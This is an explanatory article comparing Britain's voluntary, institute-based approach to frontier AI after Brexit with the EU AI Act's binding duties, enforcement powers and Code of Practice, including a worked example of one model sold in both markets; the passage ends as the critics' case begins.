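# Britain's divergence from EU AI rules after Brexit and its effect on the safety of frontier AI

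## How Britain came to regulate AI differently from the EU

The United Kingdom, which left the European Union in January 2020, has no general law on artificial intelligence. The EU has one, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. Britain instead asks its existing regulators to apply broad principles to AI in their own fields. It also funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models with their developers' agreement.

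Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. Few companies can afford the computing power to train one at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Meta and Microsoft are also American. China has several developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the best-known developer in the EU is Mistral AI in Paris. British or European rules on frontier AI therefore apply mostly to foreign companies, which are subject to them largely because they want British or European customers.

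### What Brexit changed in law

EU regulations apply in every member state without a vote in the national parliament. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, and a transition period kept it under EU law until the end of that year. EU regulations made since then do not bind Great Britain, though Northern Ireland still follows some EU rules on goods under a separate arrangement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so Britain had no vote on the text and no duty to apply it. A British company that offers an AI model in the EU must still comply with the Act there, as an American company must.

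Through the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, Parliament turned most existing EU law into domestic law. This included the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which became the "UK GDPR". A company that trains a model on personal data in Britain is therefore subject to rules that originated in the EU, but Parliament can now change them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 relaxed some of the limits on automated decision-making.

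Leaving the EU let Britain adopt a different AI law, or none. *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that some of Brexit's supporters had wanted this kind of freedom. Ministers readily presented their AI policy as a use of it.

### The white paper of March 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its policy on AI regulation in a white paper, a formal statement of what a government intends to do. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) rests on five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. People should be able to learn when an organisation is using AI and, as far as the case requires, how the system reaches its decisions. Systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights. Someone should be accountable for a system at every stage of its life, and people harmed by its decisions should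 be able to challenge them.

Ministers gave the principles no legal force. They expected existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to apply the principles with the powers they already had. In one of the government's worked examples, a fictional recruitment company uses software that shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some. The equality, data protection and employment agency regulators would write joint guidance for such companies on what information to provide, how to check suppliers and how to monitor for bias.

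The UK government based this approach on the view that risk depends on use. A chatbot that handles returns for a clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis, and a regulator that knows medicine is the right one to judge the second case. The government argued against creating a new AI regulator, which it said would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with existing expert bodies. It also argued against a new law, because rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the state's own response to later advances. It cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, who had warned against regulating too early. Ministers still expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

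The argument for regulating AI by its use does not fully cover frontier AI, as the government itself acknowledged. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can end up in thousands of products in every sector, and a defect in the model can affect all of them. Ministers accepted that such models were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit. They raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but judged it "premature" to take specific action on these models. Some regulators had also told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles, and the government's own research had found that many regulators were short of AI expertise.

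Critics attacked these weak points within months. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made 18 recommendations for strengthening the plan. *UK AI regulation*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, describes a report by a House of Commons committee that feared Britain was falling behind other countries in setting formal rules. The committee urged ministers to include a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the next King's Speech, the address in which a government lists the laws it plans to pass. The King's Speech of November 2023 contained no such bill.

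### From taskforce to institute

Besides publishing the white paper, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, initially to build up British capability in large models and help the country benefit from them. The taskforce received £100 million in initial funding. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of very powerful AI, to chair it. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its work had shifted towards measuring what the newest models could do and what harm they could cause. In November 2023, at the international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

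The institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper, lists the institute's original functions as testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The same document says the institute "is not a regulator". It does not certify any model as safe, because ministers doubted that existing tests could justify doing so. If it finds a dangerous capability, it raises the matter with the developer and the rest of government, but it cannot order a change or stop a release.

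On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its emphasis. The institute would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office. It would no longer concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. This reduced its stated remit, since its 2024 functions had included assessing the effects of AI systems on society. The change was small for the catastrophic risks that most concern frontier AI safety, and Kyle himself presented it as a sharper focus for work that would go on. The institute still had no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

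### The promised law

In the February 2024 response, a British government also made a detailed case for binding rules on frontier developers for the first time. It used the term "highly capable general-purpose AI" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Ministers now accepted that regulating these models according to their use might miss important risks.

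They illustrated the problem with another invented company, an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a large model that a foreign developer had trained on biased hiring records. The tool rejects a qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, though it had the least chance of finding the fault, while the developer, who could have fixed it, would probably escape liability.

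The UK government also doubted that developers' goodwill would last. It said that competition between them was intense, that commercial incentives might not match the public interest, and that voluntary arrangements would become harder to run as more companies reached the frontier. It expected every country to want some mandatory measures eventually. It outlined a possible British version in which thresholds based on training compute and on tests of dangerous capabilities would identify a small number of developers, who would have duties on matters such as transparency, risk management and corporate governance.

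Yet it attached so many conditions that ministers could put off legislating almost indefinitely. They would act only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, if they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would honour voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also need a targeted remedy that did not unduly dampen innovation or competition. They promised an update by the end of 2024 but were out of office by then.

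Labour had been firmer in opposition. Kyle said in February 2024 that a Labour government would replace the voluntary arrangements on testing with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results. That June, the *Kickstart economic growth* chapter of the party's election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

The government began to soften the pledge within two weeks of the election. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme of more than 35 bills included no specific proposal for it. The government was nonetheless preparing a bill, which, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, would have required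 companies to submit their large language models to the institute for testing. Ministers had planned to publish it before Christmas 2024 but delayed it until at least the following summer.

City AM attributed the delay to a fear of discouraging investment by American technology companies after the US government had turned against regulation. It relied on three unnamed Labour sources for the timetable, and ministers did not give this explanation in public, so the motive is less certain than the delay. The explanation is consistent with other events at the time. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's AI rules, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), another analysis by lawyers, connected the postponement to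 these politics. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit closed.

By the summer Kyle was talking about a comprehensive AI bill, wider than the manifesto's rule for a few companies. He put it off to the next parliamentary session, for which Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) gave May 2026 as the expected start. After that, ministers stopped giving dates. In a House of Lords exchange on 17 November, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the minister could not confirm the timing of any bill. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, declined to speculate about future sessions and pointed to existing rules, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member of the Lords had meanwhile introduced his own bill to create an AI Authority, but it never got past its first reading, according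 to *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's series on AI regulation.

The speech that opened the session on 13 May 2026, published in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It lists a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced in November 2025, and a Regulating for Growth Bill. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the growth bill would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, which is close to the opposite of the manifesto pledge. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission of an AI bill conspicuous, given how often Labour had promised to legislate. When the Lords returned to AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to the growth bill and the work of the institute, as recorded in Hansard's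 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Parliament did legislate against some uses of AI in these years. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to supply tools for generating sexual images of children or fake intimate images of adults. Labour therefore acted on its manifesto commitment on deepfakes but not on the one on frontier AI. Rough (2026) writes in *AI regulation in the UK*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that Britain has no law covering AI as a technology. This is consistent with Britain having several laws against particular uses of it.

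### The two timetables

| Date | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Leaves the EU (31 January); transition ends (31 December) | – |
| April 2021 | – | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| March 2023 | White paper: five principles, no new law | – |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute opens | – |
| December 2023 | – | Parliament and member states agree the Act's main terms |
| February 2024 | Government response foresees binding duties | – |
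| July–August 2024 | New Labour government says it will seek legislation | AI Act enters into force (1 August) |
| February 2025 | Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| July–August 2025 | Ministers put the bill off to the next session | Code of Practice appears (10 July); duties for general-purpose models begin (2 August) |
| November 2025 | Minister cannot confirm the timing of a bill | Commission proposes delaying the rules on high-risk systems |
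| May 2026 | King's Speech contains no AI bill | Provisional deal on that delay (7 May) |
| August 2026 | – | Commission gains power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models (2 August) |

The EU's delay applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and does not change the dates for general-purpose models. Frontier developers had no binding duties under the AI Act until August 2025, and the Commission could not fine them for a breach until August 2026. Developers may well have prepared in advance, but comparing their behaviour in Britain and the EU in 2023 or 2024 mostly means comparing a voluntary system with a law whose duties did not yet apply to them.

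### Brexit, the missing law and the institute

Leaving the EU, having no AI law and creating AISI were decisions that British governments made years apart and for different reasons. People who argue about Brexit and AI often treat them as a single policy.

Brexit allowed Britain to go without an AI law but did not require it to. A member state cannot opt out of an EU regulation that it dislikes, so if Britain had stayed, the AI Act's duties would have applied there from August 2025 whatever ministers in London preferred. Outside the EU, Parliament could have copied the Act, or passed the much narrower rule in Labour's manifesto, at any time after 2020, but successive governments chose not to legislate. The United States, which was never in the EU, also has no federal counterpart to the Act.

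The institute needed money, technical staff and the cooperation of developers, and EU membership does not prevent a country from getting any of these. France, which is subject to the AI Act, set up a national institute for evaluating AI in early 2025. For most of 2023, Britain was outside the EU and had neither an AI law nor an institute. The institute did not depend on the absence of a law, since the bill that ministers shelved would have required developers to submit their models to the institute.

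## What each system requires of a frontier developer

The AI Act sets out a frontier developer's duties in one chapter, and one body, the European Commission, enforces them. Britain has no such chapter. Developers there must comply with older laws on personal data, online content, consumer protection and other subjects, which separate regulators enforce.

### Which models the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers every "provider" that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. A provider is a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name, for money or free of charge. Before a British developer places a model on the EU market, it must appoint a representative established in the EU, who keeps the model's documents available to the authorities for ten years and deals with their requests. These rules are from the text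 as it stood at the end of July 2026, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The duties can apply even to a model that a developer uses only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines that cover such a model if its use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. Most of the Act's safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because the model could harm public health, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally,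 the risk must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model.

That definition would be hard to apply to a model still in training, so EU lawmakers added a numerical test. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the authorities presume that a model belongs in the category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications). A developer can work out this number from its training plan, without the testing needed to learn what a model can do.

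Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to catch. It may also catch models that have fallen well behind the frontier. The European Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators without a new law, and it is reviewing the number. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in such a case.

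*Article 52* in the same edition sets out the procedure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the same notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the argument too weak. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

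### What the developer must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers who release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

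The main safety duties are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and they apply only to models with systemic risk:

- The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
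- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that the model runs on, against cyber-attack.

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An alarming result in a developer's own laboratory would not normally meet this definition, because it has not yet had any of these consequences.

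These provisions leave developers considerable discretion. They do not specify which dangerous capabilities developers must test for or how much risk may remain at release. Developers evaluate their own models and do not need the Commission's approval before releasing them, whereas a company must get a regulator's approval before selling a medicine.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It can meet them by following a European harmonised standard, once there is one, or by showing the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright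 cover all general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, covers only those with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a developer first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and limit risks across all its most capable models. The framework defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards the developer will apply at each level. It also includes an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next level. The developer must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model will cross the threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office a copy, and it must review the framework at least once a year.

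The developer must assess every such model for four risks: help with cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks the model might pose. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with the limits in its framework. The European Commission says this work must cover the model's autonomous capabilities and its use as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. A signatory commits to go ahead with development and release only if it judges the risks acceptable.

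Because each company writes its own limits, two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaking the Code. The AI Office can question a limit that looks too lax, but it has to do so one company at a time.

The developer puts the results in a model report, which describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim one, so the AI Office can receive the full reasons for a release about three weeks after it.

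Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. These evaluators need not be public bodies. The developer does not need independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter because few organisations have the staff and the security clearance to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

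For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that run from the day on which the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

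The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day rule covers more than the Act's definition of a serious incident, since a thief can copy a model's weights without causing immediate harm.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Act gives the Commission, rather than national authorities, sole power to enforce these duties. The Commission acts through the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

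Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It has since adopted rules on how these evaluations run and how it selects the experts.

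The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93. It can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes any of these requests, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the commitment binding.

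The Commission can enforce what the articles call "requests" with fines. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its underlying duties, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take account of commitments made under the Code. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

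Developers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, but the powers to request information, evaluate models, recall them and impose fines have applied only since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act is much less clear about the AI Office's right to examine a model before release than after it. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before then. The notification duty begins earlier, so the AI Office should know that a large model is coming. But Articles 91 to 93 give it no express right to test that model before the public can use it, and a developer that has notified the Commission does not have to wait for a reply.

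### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission's new powers did. A summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies.

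The amendments did not change the safety duties of frontier developers. The amended Act keeps the 2024 version's 10^25 threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the maximum fine and the start dates for general-purpose models. One procedural change affects the Code. The Commission now decides whether a code covers the legal duties, after taking the opinion of a board of member states' representatives. Previously, the AI Office and that board made the assessment together.

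The Omnibus increased the AI Office's authority over the products that frontier developers build. Under the Act, a chatbot is an "AI system" and the model is one component of it. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system if the same company, or another in its group, developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and finance, as explained in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, when the AI Office supervises these systems it can inspect the company's premises, order the company to explain the systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The articles on models contain no comparable power to inspect premises. The AI Office can therefore supervise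 a developer that runs its own chatbot in the EU more closely than one that only licenses its model to others.

### What British regulators can do

Several British authorities could take action against a frontier developer in the summer of 2026, but the general capability of its model would not be enough to give any of them jurisdiction.

| Authority | When its powers apply | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
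| Information Commissioner's Office | The developer processes personal data, in training or in use | Order to stop the processing; fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | The product lets users share content with each other, or works as a search service | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue; court order restricting access |
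| Competition and Markets Authority | The developer misleads consumers, harms competition or takes part in a merger | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; conditions on a merger or a ban |
| Bank of England and financial regulators | The Treasury has designated the developer as a critical supplier to the financial sector | Directions, resilience tests, limits on supplying financial firms |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The developer intends its product for a medical purpose | Restriction or withdrawal of the product |

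Data protection law reaches furthest into a model's development. Training data for a large language model almost always includes information about identifiable people, so the developer needs a lawful basis for using it and must assess any high risk to those people in advance. The Information Commissioner can demand information, audit the company and order it to stop using the data. An order to stop could in principle keep a model off the market, but the Commissioner would have to justify it by the harm to people's data rights, and evidence that the model could help someone design a pathogen would not be enough.

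Regulators tend to pursue the company that offers an AI product to the public, even when another company supplies the technology. In 2023, the Information Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI, which ran on technology from OpenAI. The Commissioner believed that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, particularly for children. Snap revised its assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in 2024.

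Competition law lets the authorities examine a developer's finances and partnerships. The Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can also block or impose conditions on the takeover of a British AI company or the sale of some of its technology. They could use the Act to stop a hostile state from buying a frontier developer, but it does not apply when the developer releases a model to its own customers.

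Existing incident-reporting rules also cover only some incidents. A company must tell the Information Commissioner about a serious personal data breach within 72 hours. Some cloud providers must report service disruptions under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the Cyber Bill would amend. A developer might not have to report the theft of a model's weights under either rule if the theft involved no personal data and disrupted no service.

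No British authority could require a developer to report that it was training a model above a certain size, test for dangerous capabilities, write a safety framework, bring in an outside evaluator or hand over a model before release. Nor could any authority order a model withdrawn simply because it would help an attacker disable a power grid. AISI could ask for access under a voluntary agreement, and ministers could put pressure on a developer in private or in public, but the developer could legally refuse both.

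### One model in two markets

Suppose a company in London trains a model with 5 x 10^11 active parameters on 3 x 10^13 tokens and finishes training in September 2026. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. Many large models use only part of their network at a time, and the active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

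Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and then by six. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. The estimate for this model is:

6 x (5 x 10^11) x (3 x 10^13) = 9 x 10^25 operations

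This estimate is nine times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which the training run passes after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a ninth of the way through. The rule of thumb is rough, but the estimate would have to be at least nine times too high for the model to fall outside the presumption, and further training after the main run adds to the total.

A company that sells only in Britain does not have to tell anyone how large its model is. It must comply with data protection law as soon as it collects personal data for training. If it offers the model as a chatbot, consumer law applies, and the Online Safety Act 2023 may also apply, depending on what the chatbot does. AISI may ask to test the model, and the company can agree, agree with conditions or refuse.

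Suppose the company's own tests show the model can carry out a complex cyber-attack without help. No British law requires the company to report this result to AISI or delay the release. If AISI had access to the model and found the same thing, the company would still decide what to do. It might well act on a warning from AISI, since its reputation and legal liability to customers would be at stake.

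Britain has no penalty for failing to evaluate a model for catastrophic risks, because British law does not require such an evaluation. A developer that misuses personal data, however, could face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which is more than the 3% maximum that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the British fine could reach €800 million.

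A developer that sells throughout the United Kingdom also sells in Northern Ireland, where a listed set of EU laws on goods still applies under the Windsor Framework, which the UK and the EU agreed in 2023. Later amendments to those laws, and laws that replace them, also apply there. The AI Act is a new law that did not replace any of them, so it would apply in Northern Ireland only if the UK and the EU agreed to add it. The Act's own text gives no other basis for applying its rules on general-purpose models there, since those rules depend on a sale on the EU market.

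The rules for physical products are more complicated. The Act amends several EU laws on vehicles and other equipment to make the Commission consider the high-risk AI requirements when it writes detailed rules under them. The Omnibus also amended the EU's machinery regulation. Where such laws apply in Northern Ireland, a manufacturer who sells a tractor or an industrial robot there could face AI requirements. Those requirements would not impose the Article 55 duties on the London developer.

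If the company planned from the start to also sell in the EU, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, probably around the time it settled its training plan. If it decides on an EU launch only after training, the model has already crossed the threshold and the company should notify the Commission without delay. The Act does not spell out this second case, but a developer that waited until after the launch would have a weak defence.

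Before the launch, the company appoints its representative in the EU, completes its technical documentation, adopts a copyright policy and publishes the summary of its training data. It evaluates the model for systemic risks, reduces those it finds, and secures the weights. If it has signed the Code, it finalises its framework at least two weeks before the launch and has independent evaluators test the model, unless an exception applies. It sends the model report by launch day. The report would have to include the cyber-attack result, the safeguards the company had added and its reasons for thinking them sufficient.

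The company can then launch without waiting for approval. Because the launch comes after 2 August 2026, the AI Office can immediately request more information or access to the model. If its evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could request stronger safeguards or a recall. Refusal could lead to a fine of up to 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. If the company also ran its own chatbot in the EU and disobeyed an order about it, the penalties introduced by the Omnibus could reach about €2.7 million a day.

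British customers would probably benefit from some of this work, since a developer has little reason to maintain a less secure version of the same model for Britain. But under the Act, the Commission can recall a model only from the EU market, so the developer could lawfully keep selling it in Britain.

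## Three views of what the divergence did for safety

Supporters of the divergence think it made frontier AI safer, critics think it did harm, and sceptics think it changed little. They disagree partly because they compare Britain with different alternatives. Ministers tend to compare the voluntary system with a law that the state lacks the expertise to enforce. Campaigners compare it with a system in which AISI is backed by law. One could also compare it with what Britain would have done had it stayed in the EU.

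### The case that it helped

Supporters of the divergence start from how little governments knew about AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's paper on the new body's purpose, pointed out that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It held that governments could respond to AI effectively only if they understood the technology better. Some tests also had to be run by a government because they drew on secret national security knowledge. On this reasoning, a state that legislates before it has this expertise has to guess which dangers matter, and then has nobody who can check whether developers comply.

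Labour ministers also began by building expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the government had started with expertise in the public sector so that it could regulate quickly where things went wrong (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). At the same hearing, he doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit AI and praised the Conservatives' work at Bletchley.

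Narayan (2026), in the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, found a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is good evidence that a law needs skilled officials to enforce it, but weaker evidence for having the officials without the law, since the factory inspectors had statutes to enforce.

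Supporters also expect developers to be more open with a tester who cannot punish them. A developer that shows a regulator a dangerous flaw may be giving it evidence for a fine. If the tester cannot fine it, the developer can share an unfinished model and lend engineers to help with the testing without that risk. American pilots can similarly report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which cannot fine them. But American aviation also has a regulator with strong powers, so the example supports separating the tester from the enforcer more than it supports having no enforcer.

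Narayan told MPs on 8 July 2026 that Britain was the only country besides the United States able to test unreleased closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said Britain had gained this access through "capability, not statute", and he knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had access to models before release because of a statute. He argued that anyone who wanted to change this cooperative method should have to explain why.

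His point about statutes was still broadly true after the Commission's new powers began in August, because the AI Act gives the AI Office no express right to test a model before release. But it proves less than he needed, because if no government had tried to compel early access, no statute had failed to deliver it.

The remaining argument is that early rules would have aged badly. Sharon White, who chairs the consultancy Frontier Economics, makes it in *The UK's AI regulation opportunity*, which argues for a British "third way" between American permissiveness and European strictness. She writes that legislation is so slow that it can hardly keep up with AI. She adds that the EU's plan to set the world's rules "has failed", and that the EU is now weakening and postponing some of its own.

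The AI Act's history supports White's argument better than the postponement does. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and EU lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A British law copied from that proposal would have missed frontier AI almost entirely. The postponement did not affect frontier developers, and the Commission can adjust the compute threshold as models change. The argument is therefore strong against legislating in 2021 but much weaker against legislating in 2024, when Conservative ministers had already sketched a narrow law for a small number of developers.

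Some ministers have also denied that Britain has much of a gap to fill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied in a written answer that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan went further at Labour's conference in 2026, claiming that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but this is not a ban. Copyright law also doesn't address whether a model is dangerous.

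Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a more defensive reason on the BBC on 6 December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a law passed by Britain alone would do little to restrain developers in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their models as a result, including those it needed for its own security. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* as saying that such a law was "not something any one country could pass".

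Reynolds's argument is hard to reconcile with Narayan's. If developers work with AISI because its staff are good at finding faults, a modest law would not remove that reason. But if they would abandon Britain over a testing requirement, Britain's access was never very secure, and Narayan himself called it "very tenuous".

Most of the supporters' case could still hold if Britain had passed a law. It could have built up its expertise first and legislated afterwards, as ministers of both parties said they might. The exception is the claim that developers cooperated because nobody could punish them, which also has the least evidence. Narayan credited the institute's skill instead. The claim would look wrong if developers gave the AI Office, which can fine them, the same early access to models and willing help that they gave AISI.

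### The case that it hurt

At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop developers from releasing the models that AISI tested. Narayan agreed and added that Britain could not stop capable models from coming out of China either. Critics see this inability as the main defect of the voluntary system.

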